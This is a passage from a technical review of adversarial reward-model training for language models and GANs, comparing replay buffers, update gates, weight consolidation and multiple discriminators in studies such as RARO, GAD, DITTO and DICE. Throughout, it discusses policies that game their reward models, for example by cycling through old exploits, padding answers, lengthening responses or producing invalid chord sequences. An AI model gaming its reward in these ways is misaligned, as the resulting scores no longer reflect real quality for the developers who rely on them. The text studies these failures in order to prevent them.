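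In control, the policy usually gets a reward at every step, and this can produce good results even when the discriminator has learned nothing. Kostrikov and colleagues froze an untrained discriminator that gave every action a probability of 0.5. Under GAIL's usual reward, each step then gave a reward of −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69, so the policy learned to stay upright for longer. It reached about a third of the expert's score in Hopper without using any demonstrations. A policy can therefore score well in control even when the reward model is poor. When a language model gets one score for each finished response, a constant score gives GRPO no learning signal.

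A control policy also has to pass through a series of situations, and a bad reward in one can keep it from reaching the next. A new robot policy starts out clumsy, so it needs a reward that still makes sense for clumsy behavior. A language model usually starts from supervised fine-tuning and writes the whole response before the reward model scores it. It therefore matters less if the reward model forgets very early outputs, unless developers reuse the reward model.

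Language models have a much larger space of possible outputs than the robot that poured almonds. The robot's state consisted of 40 numbers, and movements that are close in those numbers tend to be similar. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of 1,000 tokens. A buffer can hold only a negligible fraction of them, so replay depends on the reward model learning general features, such as repetition, instead of memorizing the stored wording.

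A robot has to move to produce a new negative, while a language model already generates fresh responses for its own update. In the runs by Ma and colleagues, those responses could fill the reward model's whole batch, so replacing half of them with old ones saved no sampling. Replay therefore offers little of the sampling saving that motivated Discriminator-Actor-Critic, and is worth using only if it improves the reward. Stored responses also take up little space, so developers don't need to copy the short windows that some earlier systems used.

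## What tests on language models show

Three groups have trained language models with and without historical negatives. *ColdGANs* reported almost no difference, but its replay share was only 1%. The other two groups took half of the reward model's negatives from a buffer. Cai and colleagues found a large benefit in one small model, and Ma and colleagues found a small benefit in two larger ones. Several other runs used no replay and still produced good policies.

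### RARO with and without its buffer

In RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), the method of Cai and colleagues, a single language model acts as both the policy and the reward model, or critic. As the policy, it reasons about a question and answers it. As the critic, it reads a question with two answers, one from the demonstrations and one from the policy. It reasons about them, then either picks the one it takes to be the expert's or calls a tie. Reinforcement learning trains both roles. For math problems, the rewards are:

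| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Calls a tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |

Cai and colleagues tested the parts of this design on DeepMath, a set of about 103,000 math problems with known answers. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters and removed one part of the design at a time.

| Version | Accuracy on 635 test problems |
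|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4% |
| No ties | 38.6% |
| Critic judges one answer at a time | 36.9% |
| Critic doesn't reason before judging | 35.9% |
| No replay buffer | 35.4% |

Removing the buffer lowered accuracy the most, although removing the critic's reasoning lowered it almost as much, with the two drops within half a point of each other. Without the buffer, adversarial training did no better than supervised fine-tuning on the same demonstrations, which reached 35.7%. A policy rewarded by an exact checker reached 50.9%.

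The gap of 5.9 percentage points amounts to about 37 test problems. Cai and colleagues estimated a standard deviation of 1.8 or 1.9 points for each accuracy by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing test problems at random with replacement and recalculating the accuracy. If the two errors are independent, the gap has a standard deviation of √(1.9² + 1.8²) ≈ 2.6 points. The gap is 2.3 times that, so luck in the choice of test problems is unlikely to explain it.

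But bootstrapping over test problems doesn't measure how much the result would change if the same version were retrained with a different random seed. Adversarial training can vary a lot between runs, and the ablation gives a single accuracy for each version. If two runs of the same version often differed by 5 points, a gap of 5.9 points between versions would be weak evidence that one is better.

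### How the run without replay failed

Without the buffer, the critic's reward began to swing severely after about 300 steps. The critic eventually called ties by default, and the policy stopped improving. Under the reward table, if all the responses to a question end in a tie, each earns 0.6, so GRPO has no differences to learn from. A critic that often misjudges answers would settle on ties because it earns 0.55 for a tie but only 0.5 on average for guessing between two answers. Picking an answer earns it more on average only if it is right more than 55% of the time.

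Cai and colleagues attribute the swings to the policy cycling through a fixed set of exploits as the critic forgot them. Their evidence is the curve of the critic's reward, which can't show whether an exploit is old or new. They don't list the exploits or show an old one returning.

Replay could also have helped without preventing any exploit from returning. For example, if early answers were worse, the critic might be right about 80% of old pairs but only 52% of fresh ones. Training on only fresh pairs would then reward it for always calling a tie. With old pairs in the batch, it would get more reward by picking one answer over the other in some of them, and it would keep training on comparing answers. The version without critic reasoning also collapsed into constant ties, even though it had the buffer, so this kind of collapse is not specific to forgetting.

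Because the policy and critic share weights, every update that trains the model to solve math problems also changes the critic, which could erase what the critic had learned even if its negatives never changed. The version with separate models kept the buffer. Removing it would show whether replay is still needed when policy training can't change the reward model.

The reported gap may also understate the damage at the end of training. For each method, Cai and colleagues evaluated the checkpoint that did best on validation problems. If they did the same in the ablations, the 35.4% probably comes from a checkpoint saved before the collapse.

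### RARO on poems and number puzzles

Replay did not keep training steady on every task. Cai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 40,000 published poems, each paired with a short prompt that GPT-5 wrote for it. The policy's and critic's rewards oscillated, as did the policy's reward on validation prompts, although the overall trend was upward. The buffer held all past outputs, so the loss of older ones can't explain the oscillation.

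The final policy was still much better than the alternatives. GPT-5 preferred its poems to the published ones 25.0% of the time, compared with 5.9% for supervised fine-tuning. Cai and colleagues did not run the poetry task without the buffer, so the oscillation might have been worse without it. They suggest that some of it may reflect the task itself, since several poetic styles can be equally good.

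In one test, the policy had to combine four numbers to make 24. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters solved 54.4% of the puzzles when trained with RARO and 57.7% when rewarded by an exact checker. With 3 billion parameters, accuracy rose at first and then declined under both methods. An exact checker doesn't change during training, so a decline in the policy's accuracy doesn't by itself show that the reward model has forgotten something. Cai and colleagues suspect that the decline came from a numerical mismatch between the software that generates responses and the software that trains the model.

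### Persistent negatives

Ma and colleagues ran the more carefully controlled comparison. Their baseline was generative adversarial distillation (GAD), a method from Ye and colleagues that trains the reward model on only the latest outputs. In the replay version, old outputs replaced half of the fresh ones, so extra training examples for the reward model can't explain any gain.

The tests used two policies, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on responses from GPT-5 Chat. Each policy had three pairs of runs with different random seeds. The two runs in a pair started from the same warm-up checkpoint, used the same data order and settings, and differed only in the negatives.

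Three language models then judged the policy's responses to four sets of prompts. Each judge marked the policy's response and a reference answer from 1 to 10. The score was the policy's mark as a percentage of the two marks combined, so 50 means equal marks. If the reference gets 8, a one-point gain in the score near 50 corresponds to about 0.3 marks for the policy's response. The table shows averages over the four sets.

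| Policy | Judge | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | GAD | With replay | Gain over GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.1 | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen | Qwen3.5-27B | 41.5 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen | Gemma-3-27B | 42.4 | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama | Qwen2.5-72B | 46.0 | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 | 1.0 |
| Llama | Qwen3.5-27B | 37.5 | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 1.1 |
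| Llama | Gemma-3-27B | 39.8 | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 | 2.0 |

Replay scored higher in all 24 combinations of policy, judge and prompt set. These results are not independent, because all three judges marked the same responses to the same prompts, and the four prompt sets tested the same trained policies. One lucky training run could therefore raise many of the 24 scores at once. If replay made no difference, the chance of 24 wins would be higher than the roughly 1 in 17 million expected from independent tests.

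The six pairs of training runs are the closest thing to independent tests. If replay made no difference, it would still win all six by chance 1 time in 64. Ma and colleagues treat the 24 results as a sign of robustness, not as separate tests. The agreement between judges does make it less likely that the gain reflects one judge's preferences.

The measured benefit of replay also depends on the strength of the GAD baseline. In Ma and colleagues' tests with a Qwen policy and a Qwen judge, GAD beat supervised fine-tuning by half a point or less. In the original experiments by Ye and colleagues, GAD beat fine-tuning by about 1.7 points with the same policy and GPT-4o as the judge. Ma and colleagues list 748 adversarial steps, about half as many as the original. If their GAD runs were undertrained, part of replay's benefit may have been that it helped the policy learn faster. This concern is weaker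 for Llama, where GAD beat fine-tuning by 1.1 to 2.4 points.

### What a 16-step memory can show

In one pair of runs, Ma and colleagues also measured the reward model's accuracy on fresh outputs before each update.

| | GAD | With replay |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 89.4% | 90.3% |
| Standard deviation over the run | 8.7 points | 6.8 points |
| Lowest accuracy | 41.4% | 46.1% |
| Measurements below 50% | 6 | 1 |

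Accuracy below 50% means the reward model scores the policy's responses above the demonstrations more often than not. This happened six times without replay and once with it, which is less than 1% of measurements in each run. Neighboring measurements come from almost the same policy and reward model, so several of these dips could belong to a single episode. The two runs also had different policies, so the curve with replay may be steadier because its policy's responses were easier to tell apart from the demonstrations.

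The measurements cover only fresh outputs, so the dips don't show whether an old exploit returned or the policy found a new one. The buffer also covers only 16 steps, so the experiment can't show whether replay protects against failures from much earlier in the run.

The experiment can show that recent history is useful. Training on a failure for a few extra steps after the policy stops producing it might leave a more lasting penalty in the weights. But with a learning rate of one in a million, the policy probably changes little in 16 steps, so most stored outputs would resemble current ones. The gains are more likely to come from a smoother reward than from a memory of old failures. Repeating the runs with a reservoir that covers all 748 steps would help separate the two explanations.

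Ma and colleagues came close to testing for forgetting directly. They used the final reward models from both runs to score 1,024 responses from the warm-up policy, eight for each of 128 held-out prompts. The two models' rankings of the eight responses to each prompt had an average correlation of 0.80. Replay may therefore have changed how the reward model ranks responses, but two GAD runs with different seeds might disagree just as much.

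Those responses date from the start of adversarial training, so they are a good test set for forgetting. The reported results don't include how often each final reward model still scores the demonstrations above those responses. A higher rate for the model trained with replay would be much stronger evidence that replay reduces forgetting than the smoother accuracy curve is.

### Latest-only runs that trained well

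Ye and colleagues' GAD experiments show that latest-only training can work on ordinary chat. The researchers trained five policies on GPT-5 Chat responses, and GPT-4o scored the results on the same scale. The table shows the average score across their four test sets, weighted equally.

| Policy | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.0 | 46.5 | 48.2 |
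| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.4 | 48.6 | 50.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 49.6 | 49.5 | 51.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.9 | 47.5 | 48.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.5 | 48.7 | 49.7 |

GAD beat supervised fine-tuning for every policy on every test set. The largest policy trained with GAD scored above GPT-5 Chat, which averaged 50.3. Human raters compared three of the GAD policies with their earlier and fine-tuned versions. In almost all comparisons, they preferred the GAD response more than half the time and the other response less than 30% of the time.

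These results rule out the strongest claim for replay, that latest-only training always fails, but they don't show that old failures never returned. Ye and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 50 steps and reported the one with the highest GPT-4o score among those with an acceptable response length. A policy that cycled between good and bad behavior could still have produced a good checkpoint. Ye and colleagues also didn't test whether later reward models recognized early outputs.

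Longer responses may have helped the scores, so the results call for some caution. On chat prompts from the training source, the demonstrator, GPT-5 Chat, averaged 329 tokens per response, while the five GAD policies averaged between 372 and 439. Supervised fine-tuning produced averages of 318 to 329. The GAD responses were far shorter than the 1,300 tokens reached with a frozen reward model, but latest-only training did not fully correct the extra length. Ma and colleagues give no response lengths, so length could also have affected their comparison.

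In most of the experiments by Bou and colleagues, the judge also trained without replay, and with a large enough judge the policies did about as well as those rewarded by an exact checker, or better. But when Ye and colleagues used GAD to train a 3-billion-parameter policy, replacing the 3-billion-parameter reward model with a 7-billion-parameter one lowered the score on chat prompts from 48.9 to 47.8. Reward model size alone therefore doesn't explain which runs without replay succeed.

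RARO differs from these methods in several ways that could make replay more valuable. Its critic shares weights with the policy, while the other methods use separate models. RARO trains its critic through reinforcement learning on sampled verdicts, and each verdict gives the policy one of only three rewards. GAD and the method of Bou and colleagues train their reward models directly on labeled examples, and the scores can take any value in a range. GAD also starts with a policy already trained on the demonstrations. None of these experiments varied both replay and one of these features, so it is unclear which of them matters.

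### Pooling comparisons across rounds

Some evidence comes from preference training, where the reward model learns from comparisons between two policy outputs. In the four-round experiment by Wolf and colleagues, pooling the comparisons from all rounds probably helped mainly by adding data. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts, so by round four the pooled version had about 4,000 comparisons, while the version using only the latest round had 1,000.

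The reward models had 70 million parameters in the main experiments, and the policies had 410 million. After one round, the larger model that stood in for human judges gave negative scores to policies that had moved far enough from their starting point. By round four, policies at the same distance scored above zero, even when the reward model had trained on only the latest comparisons. New comparisons therefore prevented the worst failures, whether or not the reward model also trained on old ones.

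Each round's reward model started afresh, so it could not forget earlier rounds. This experiment also used more random seeds than the experiments above, with four for the latest-only version and eight for the others.

When Wolf and colleagues carried the policy over from one round to the next, it lost variety, and its average score did not rise above zero in rounds three and four. The reward model in that run had trained on a sample from all the rounds, so old data did not help a policy that had already lost its variety. When they restarted the policy from its original checkpoint each round, the same sampling method gave steady improvement.

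### When the policy is its own reward model

Replay has also appeared in methods based on *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. The policy implies a reward of its own:

r(x, y) = β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

where π is the policy, π_ref is a reference copy and β is a constant. A response has a positive reward if training has made it more likely than it was under the reference copy, and a negative one if training has made it less likely. DPO puts this reward into the Bradley–Terry loss, so it raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one.

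Suppose training reduces the probability of a padded answer from 1% to 0.01%. With β = 0.1, the padded answer's reward is 0.1 × log 0.01 ≈ −0.46. If the policy goes back to padding 1% of its answers, that reward returns to zero, so the same change in the network is both a relapse by the policy and forgetting by the reward model.

Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, used DPO to teach a model an individual author's style from seven pieces of writing. Their method, DITTO, treats those pieces as better than anything the model writes. In each batch, 70% of the comparisons pair a demonstration with a current output, 20% pair a demonstration with an output from an earlier version of the model, and 10% pair a newer output with an older one. In that last group, DITTO labels the newer output as better.

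Researchers tested versions of the method with parts removed, using emails and blog posts by ten authors. GPT-4 judged which of two generated texts was closer to the author's own writing.

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 70.1% |
| No comparisons between newer and older outputs | 68.1% |
| No replayed comparisons with demonstrations | 63.6% |
| All negatives sampled at the start | 57.3% |

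Replay added 6.5 points, but sampling new outputs during training added almost twice as much. The version without replay probably still had some old outputs among its negatives, from the comparisons between newer and older outputs. The table gives no error margins, but in the main test on these authors, the full method's win rate had a standard error of 2.3 points. The 2-point gap could therefore easily be noise, while the 6.5-point gap is less likely to be.

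Shaikh and colleagues attribute the benefit of replay to less overfitting. With only seven demonstrations, outputs from a single version of the policy provide a narrow set of negatives, and outputs from earlier versions add variety. The researchers did not test whether the policy returned to old failures without replay. Training involved only a few rounds of sampling, and performance declined after about six. The DITTO results therefore support using old outputs when demonstrations are scarce, but they provide little evidence about forgetting in long training runs.

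Comparisons between newer and older outputs rest on a riskier assumption, because they help only if the policy is getting better. If the policy began to pad its answers, these comparisons would label the padded answers as better than the earlier ones and reinforce the padding.

### Replaying trusted labels

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, introduced DICE, a method that replays old preference pairs instead of old failures. They started with a model that had already been trained with DPO on a large preference dataset. In each round, the model generated 16 responses to each prompt, and the responses with the highest and lowest reward implied by the model itself formed a new training pair. They mixed these new pairs with pairs from the original dataset.

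The implied reward in DICE reflects only what the latest round of training changed, because the previous policy becomes the new reference copy after each round. In the padding example, the original training cut the probability of padding from 1% to 0.01%, which gives padding a reward of −0.46 in round one. If round one leaves the probability at 0.01%, the reward for padding in round two is zero. The policy may still avoid padding, but the reward no longer discourages it. Pairs from the original dataset can discourage it again.

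Chen and colleagues tried five replay shares over two rounds with Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, and a share of one half worked best. They also tested replay with different penalties for long responses. The table shows how often a judge preferred the model's response to GPT-4 Turbo's after round one, with a correction for length. The model started at 12.7%.

| Length penalty when choosing pairs | No replay | Half replay |
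|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 15.9% |
| Tuned | 18.9% | 19.0% |
| Twice the tuned value | 14.4% | 14.9% |

Replay made almost no difference with the tuned length penalty. It helped most when there was no length penalty and the model's own reward favored long responses, which suggests that the old pairs worked mainly by diluting faulty labels. Without the correction for length, replay lowered the win rate at the tuned setting from 19.3% to 17.7%, while the average response became 12% shorter. Which replay method looks better can therefore depend on how the judge treats length.

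Continuing to train Zephyr on only the original pairs raised its length-corrected win rate to 13.4% in the first round, but a second round reduced it to about 5%. A Llama 3 model trained the same way did not collapse.

Chen and colleagues introduced replay partly because they feared that the policy would forget what it had learned from the original preferences. The policy and its implied reward share the same weights, so forgetting could have affected either, but they measured only the quality of new responses. The replayed pairs also had trusted labels for both the better and the worse response, whereas an old policy output in a replay buffer has only a record of where it came from.

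## Other ways to steady the reward model, and what replay cannot fix

A replay buffer holds only outputs that the policy has already produced, so it doesn't help with new exploits. It also doesn't fix a reward model that is too weak or too strong, or stop rotation between two models when neither has forgotten anything. Other measures address these problems, and some also reduce forgetting without storing any text.

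### New exploits

In Bou and colleagues' grant-abstract run, new outputs kept fooling the judge even though it still recognized the replayed ones. The quality of the abstracts also fluctuated. The rate at which they fooled outside language models dropped several times during training before recovering.

Updating the reward model more often shortens the time during which the policy can gain reward from a new exploit. If a simple rule can detect the failure, a fixed penalty works even sooner, because it needs no examples. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to play chords under a live melody. Its reward combined a score for how well the chords fit the melody, several rule-based penalties, and the output of a discriminator that compared the model's chords with those in real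 songs. When they removed the penalties but kept the discriminator, the policy learned to gain reward with invalid chord sequences. Restoring only the penalty for invalid output made the sequences valid again.

### Reward models that are too weak

Replay cannot make a small reward model capable of judging a hard task. Bou and colleagues' multiplication policy reached 86.1% accuracy with a 0.6-billion-parameter reward model and 94.9% with a 4-billion-parameter one. On the arithmetic-expression task, the policy scored 0.718 with a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model and 0.878 with a 32-billion-parameter one. The obvious remedy is a larger reward model, or one that reasons before it judges.

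A reward model's accuracy can be low because the model is too weak or because the policy's answers have become as good as the demonstrations. The second happened in the multiplication runs, where judge accuracy approached 50% but answers with smaller errors still tended to score higher. Developers can tell the two cases apart by inserting errors into demonstrations. A capable reward model should score the damaged versions lower than the originals, even when it can't distinguish the originals from the policy's outputs.

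When two answers are equally good, a critic that has to pick one must guess, so the policy's responses receive rewards of 1 or 0 at random and the policy trains on noise. A tie option avoids this. The critic that Cai and colleagues trained ended up declaring a tie in about 70% of its verdicts. Removing the option lowered accuracy by 2.7 points, but that difference is only about as large as its standard error. Varying the rewards for a tie had little effect, with validation accuracy staying between 40.2% and 42.0%.

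### Reward models that are too strong

A reward model can also separate outputs from demonstrations so easily that it scores every output almost equally low. Suppose it gives eight responses probabilities between 0.0010 and 0.0011 of being a demonstration. GRPO divides these small differences by their standard deviation, which turns them into full-sized advantages, so the policy may learn from noise. In versions of GRPO that skip this division, the advantages are too small for the policy to learn much. Old negatives don't help, since they are usually even easier to tell from demonstrations.

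An *update gate* pauses the reward model until the policy catches up. Bou and colleagues base theirs on accuracy, while Wu and colleagues use the discriminator's reward, −log(1 − D), where D is the probability it gives to a chord sequence being real. During the first 200 policy updates, Wu and colleagues updated the discriminator once every five policy updates. After that, they updated it only when its average reward over the last three policy updates exceeded 1, which corresponds to D above 0.63 if all sequences score alike. This happened only 27 times in the remaining 800 policy updates.

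This method took all its negatives from the current policy. The queue in its pseudocode holds the last three reward values, not old outputs. The method is therefore another example of latest-only training that worked, though its discriminator updated so rarely that it had few chances to forget.

The table shows averages over three random seeds. Harmony is the share of time the melody note belongs to the chord, and diversity is roughly the number of distinct chord patterns.

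| Training | Harmony | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Without the discriminator | 0.477 | 20.9 |
| With the discriminator | 0.497 | 25.5 |
| Real songs | 0.727 | 27.9 |

Twelve experienced musicians also played with the system and rated it significantly higher than an earlier reinforcement-learning system for how quickly it adapted and how much control they felt they had. But Wu and colleagues didn't train a version with the discriminator but without the gate, so the results don't show that the gate was necessary.

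Limiting the discriminator's input may also keep it from becoming too strong. In the main experiments, the discriminator received only the chords. When it also received the melody, diversity fell from 26.6 to 23.5 in a single comparison. Wu and colleagues suspect that the extra information made the training songs easier to memorize.

Both versions in the table had a KL penalty, with a weight of 0.001, and a bonus for varied output, but these alone did not prevent the loss of diversity. A KL penalty penalizes exploits and improvements alike. Damani and colleagues also describe it as generally less effective than the discriminator at keeping outputs diverse and similar in structure to human ones. Its main use here is to slow changes in the policy, which leaves time to update the reward model.

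### Damping rotation

A *gradient penalty* adds the squared slope of the score with respect to the input to the reward model's loss. Training then flattens the score unless fitting the data requires a steep slope.

In the Dirac-GAN, a penalty of (γ/2)ψ² subtracts γψ from the slope's rate of change, which damps the rotation. With γ = 0.2, the distance from the equilibrium shrinks by about 47% each lap. This penalty is harder to apply to text because tokens are discrete, so the slope with respect to them is undefined. Developers would have to penalize the slope with respect to the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the network.

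An averaged copy of the reward model addresses a different problem, which is abrupt changes in the reward. One copy trains normally, and the other scores the policy's responses. After each update, the scoring copy moves a fraction τ of the way toward the trained one:

scoring weights ← (1 − τ) × scoring weights + τ × trained weights

With τ = 0.1, the scoring copy reflects 10% of a lasting change in the trained weights after one update and 65% after ten. This smooths out noise but delays the response to a new exploit.

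That delay makes rotation worse. If the policy in the Dirac-GAN follows a scoring copy that lags by only 0.1 units of time, the circle becomes an outward spiral that grows by about 36% per lap. Bou and colleagues didn't test their averaged judge separately from replay, so the effect of averaging alone is unknown.

### Protecting important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Liang and colleagues applied to GANs, adds this term to the discriminator's loss:

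(λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is an average of its past values, and Fᵢ is large if small changes in that weight used to strongly affect the loss. The constant λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Weights that had little effect on the loss can still change freely as the reward model learns about new outputs.

Early discriminators are poor, so the method gradually discounts them. In the setting that worked best on the eight clusters, Liang and colleagues updated the averages every ten steps and reduced the influence of older values by 1% each time, so a value's influence halves in about 690 steps.

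EWC stores no outputs, but it needs two extra numbers for every weight. For a 7-billion-parameter reward model, that is 28 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, far more than most text buffers need. The importance estimates may not justify the extra memory. On the eight clusters, pulling all weights equally toward their recent average scored 7.31, compared with 7.67 for EWC.

### Several discriminators

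Instead of protecting one discriminator's weights, Mangalam and Garg (2021), in *Overcoming Mode Collapse with Adaptive Multi Adversarial Training*, add discriminators during training. Their method, AMAT, works as follows:

1. Start with one discriminator and set aside a few real images, at most one of each kind.
2. Score these images regularly with every discriminator. If one discriminator's score for an image is far above the average, the generator has probably stopped producing that kind of image, so add a new discriminator.
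3. Give each generated image to the discriminator that scores it lowest, and train only that one on it. Some of the time, choose a discriminator at random instead.
4. Train the generator on a weighted average of the scores, with the most weight on the lowest.

Step 3 lets the discriminators specialize. A discriminator that recognizes an old kind of image trains less often on other kinds, so it is less likely to lose that ability. The trigger in step 2 detects missing kinds of real images, not forgotten failures. With one discriminator, the highest score always equals the average, so for positive scores the published formula could never add a second discriminator. The procedure actually used probably differs from the published one.

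Mangalam and Garg measured results on CIFAR-10 with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. For BigGAN, a strong image generator, AMAT reduced FID from 8.94 to 6.11, a 32% drop. Training with a single discriminator about as large as all of AMAT's combined gave an FID of 10.5, so extra capacity doesn't explain the gain.

Adding discriminators did not always help. A version with more than seven discriminators scored 14.2, worse than BigGAN with one. A version that assigned generated images at random scored 12.5, which suggests that the benefit depends on the discriminators specializing.

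EWC and AMAT helped less when the discriminator already had a constraint on its slope. *Spectral normalization*, one such constraint, limits how strongly each layer can respond to changes in its input. The table shows FID on CIFAR-10 with and without each method.

| Existing constraint | Without → with EWC | Without → with AMAT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 → 34.8 | 28.9 → 16.4 |
| Gradient penalty | 30.2 → 29.7 | 19.2 → 17.2 |
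| Spectral normalization | 27.2 → 25.5 | 14.2 → 13.8 |

The rows differ in other ways, such as the loss, and BigGAN gained a lot from AMAT even though it already had spectral normalization. Still, when a method seems to reduce forgetting in an unconstrained GAN, much of the improvement may come from general stabilization. Tests of replay could overestimate its benefit for the same reason, so developers should compare it against a reward model that already has a basic constraint.

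Another option is to average saved discriminators, and Luo and colleagues averaged 100. With their full method, the learned reward agreed with the true reward on 91–94% of policy updates, compared with 33–75% for GAIL with replay. Part of that gap may come from hiding the simulation's physics from the discriminators. The experiment also doesn't show whether averaging prevents cycling, because they used the average only to train new policies, while the original policy learned from the current discriminator.

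Averaging also dilutes a penalty that only one discriminator gives. Using the lowest score, which AMAT approximates, would keep the full penalty, but a single mistaken discriminator could then block a good answer.

### Choosing what to try first

The last column shows whether each recommendation rests on experiments or on reasoning.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Try first | Sign that it worked | Basis |
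|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on old failures drops, and one of them returns | Reward forgetting | Historical negatives from a long-memory buffer | Accuracy recovers on old outputs kept out of training, and the failure stays rare | Experiments for better final results; reasoning for preventing returns |
| Accuracy stays high on old outputs but keeps dropping on fresh ones | New exploits | More frequent reward-model updates, plus fixed penalties for failures that a rule can detect | Drops become shorter, and independent ratings improve | Reasoning for faster updates; one music experiment for fixed penalties |
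| The reward model misses errors inserted into demonstrations | Reward model too weak | A larger reward model, or one that reasons | It catches the errors, and the policy improves on an independent measure | Experiments with language models |
| A pairwise critic changes its verdict when it judges the same pair again | Forced guessing between similar answers | A tie option | Verdicts become consistent without turning into constant ties | One language-model experiment, with a gap that could be chance |
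| Accuracy is near 100%, and scores within a group are almost equal | Reward model too strong | An update gate | Score gaps widen and match independent ratings | Reasoning; successful runs used gates but didn't test them separately |
| Outputs swing between opposite faults, while accuracy on old outputs stays high | Rotation | A gradient penalty | Swings shrink over time | Mathematics in a toy model; reasoning for language models |
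| Scores for a fixed set of responses jump after each update | Noisy reward-model updates | An averaged scoring copy | Scores change smoothly, and new exploits don't last longer | Reasoning |
| The policy stops producing some kinds of good answer | Lost variety | Several specialized reward models | The missing kinds return without a loss of quality | Experiments with images; reasoning for language models |
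| Outputs drift far from the reference copy before the reward model reacts | Policy changing too fast | A stronger KL penalty | Drift slows while independent ratings keep improving | Reasoning |
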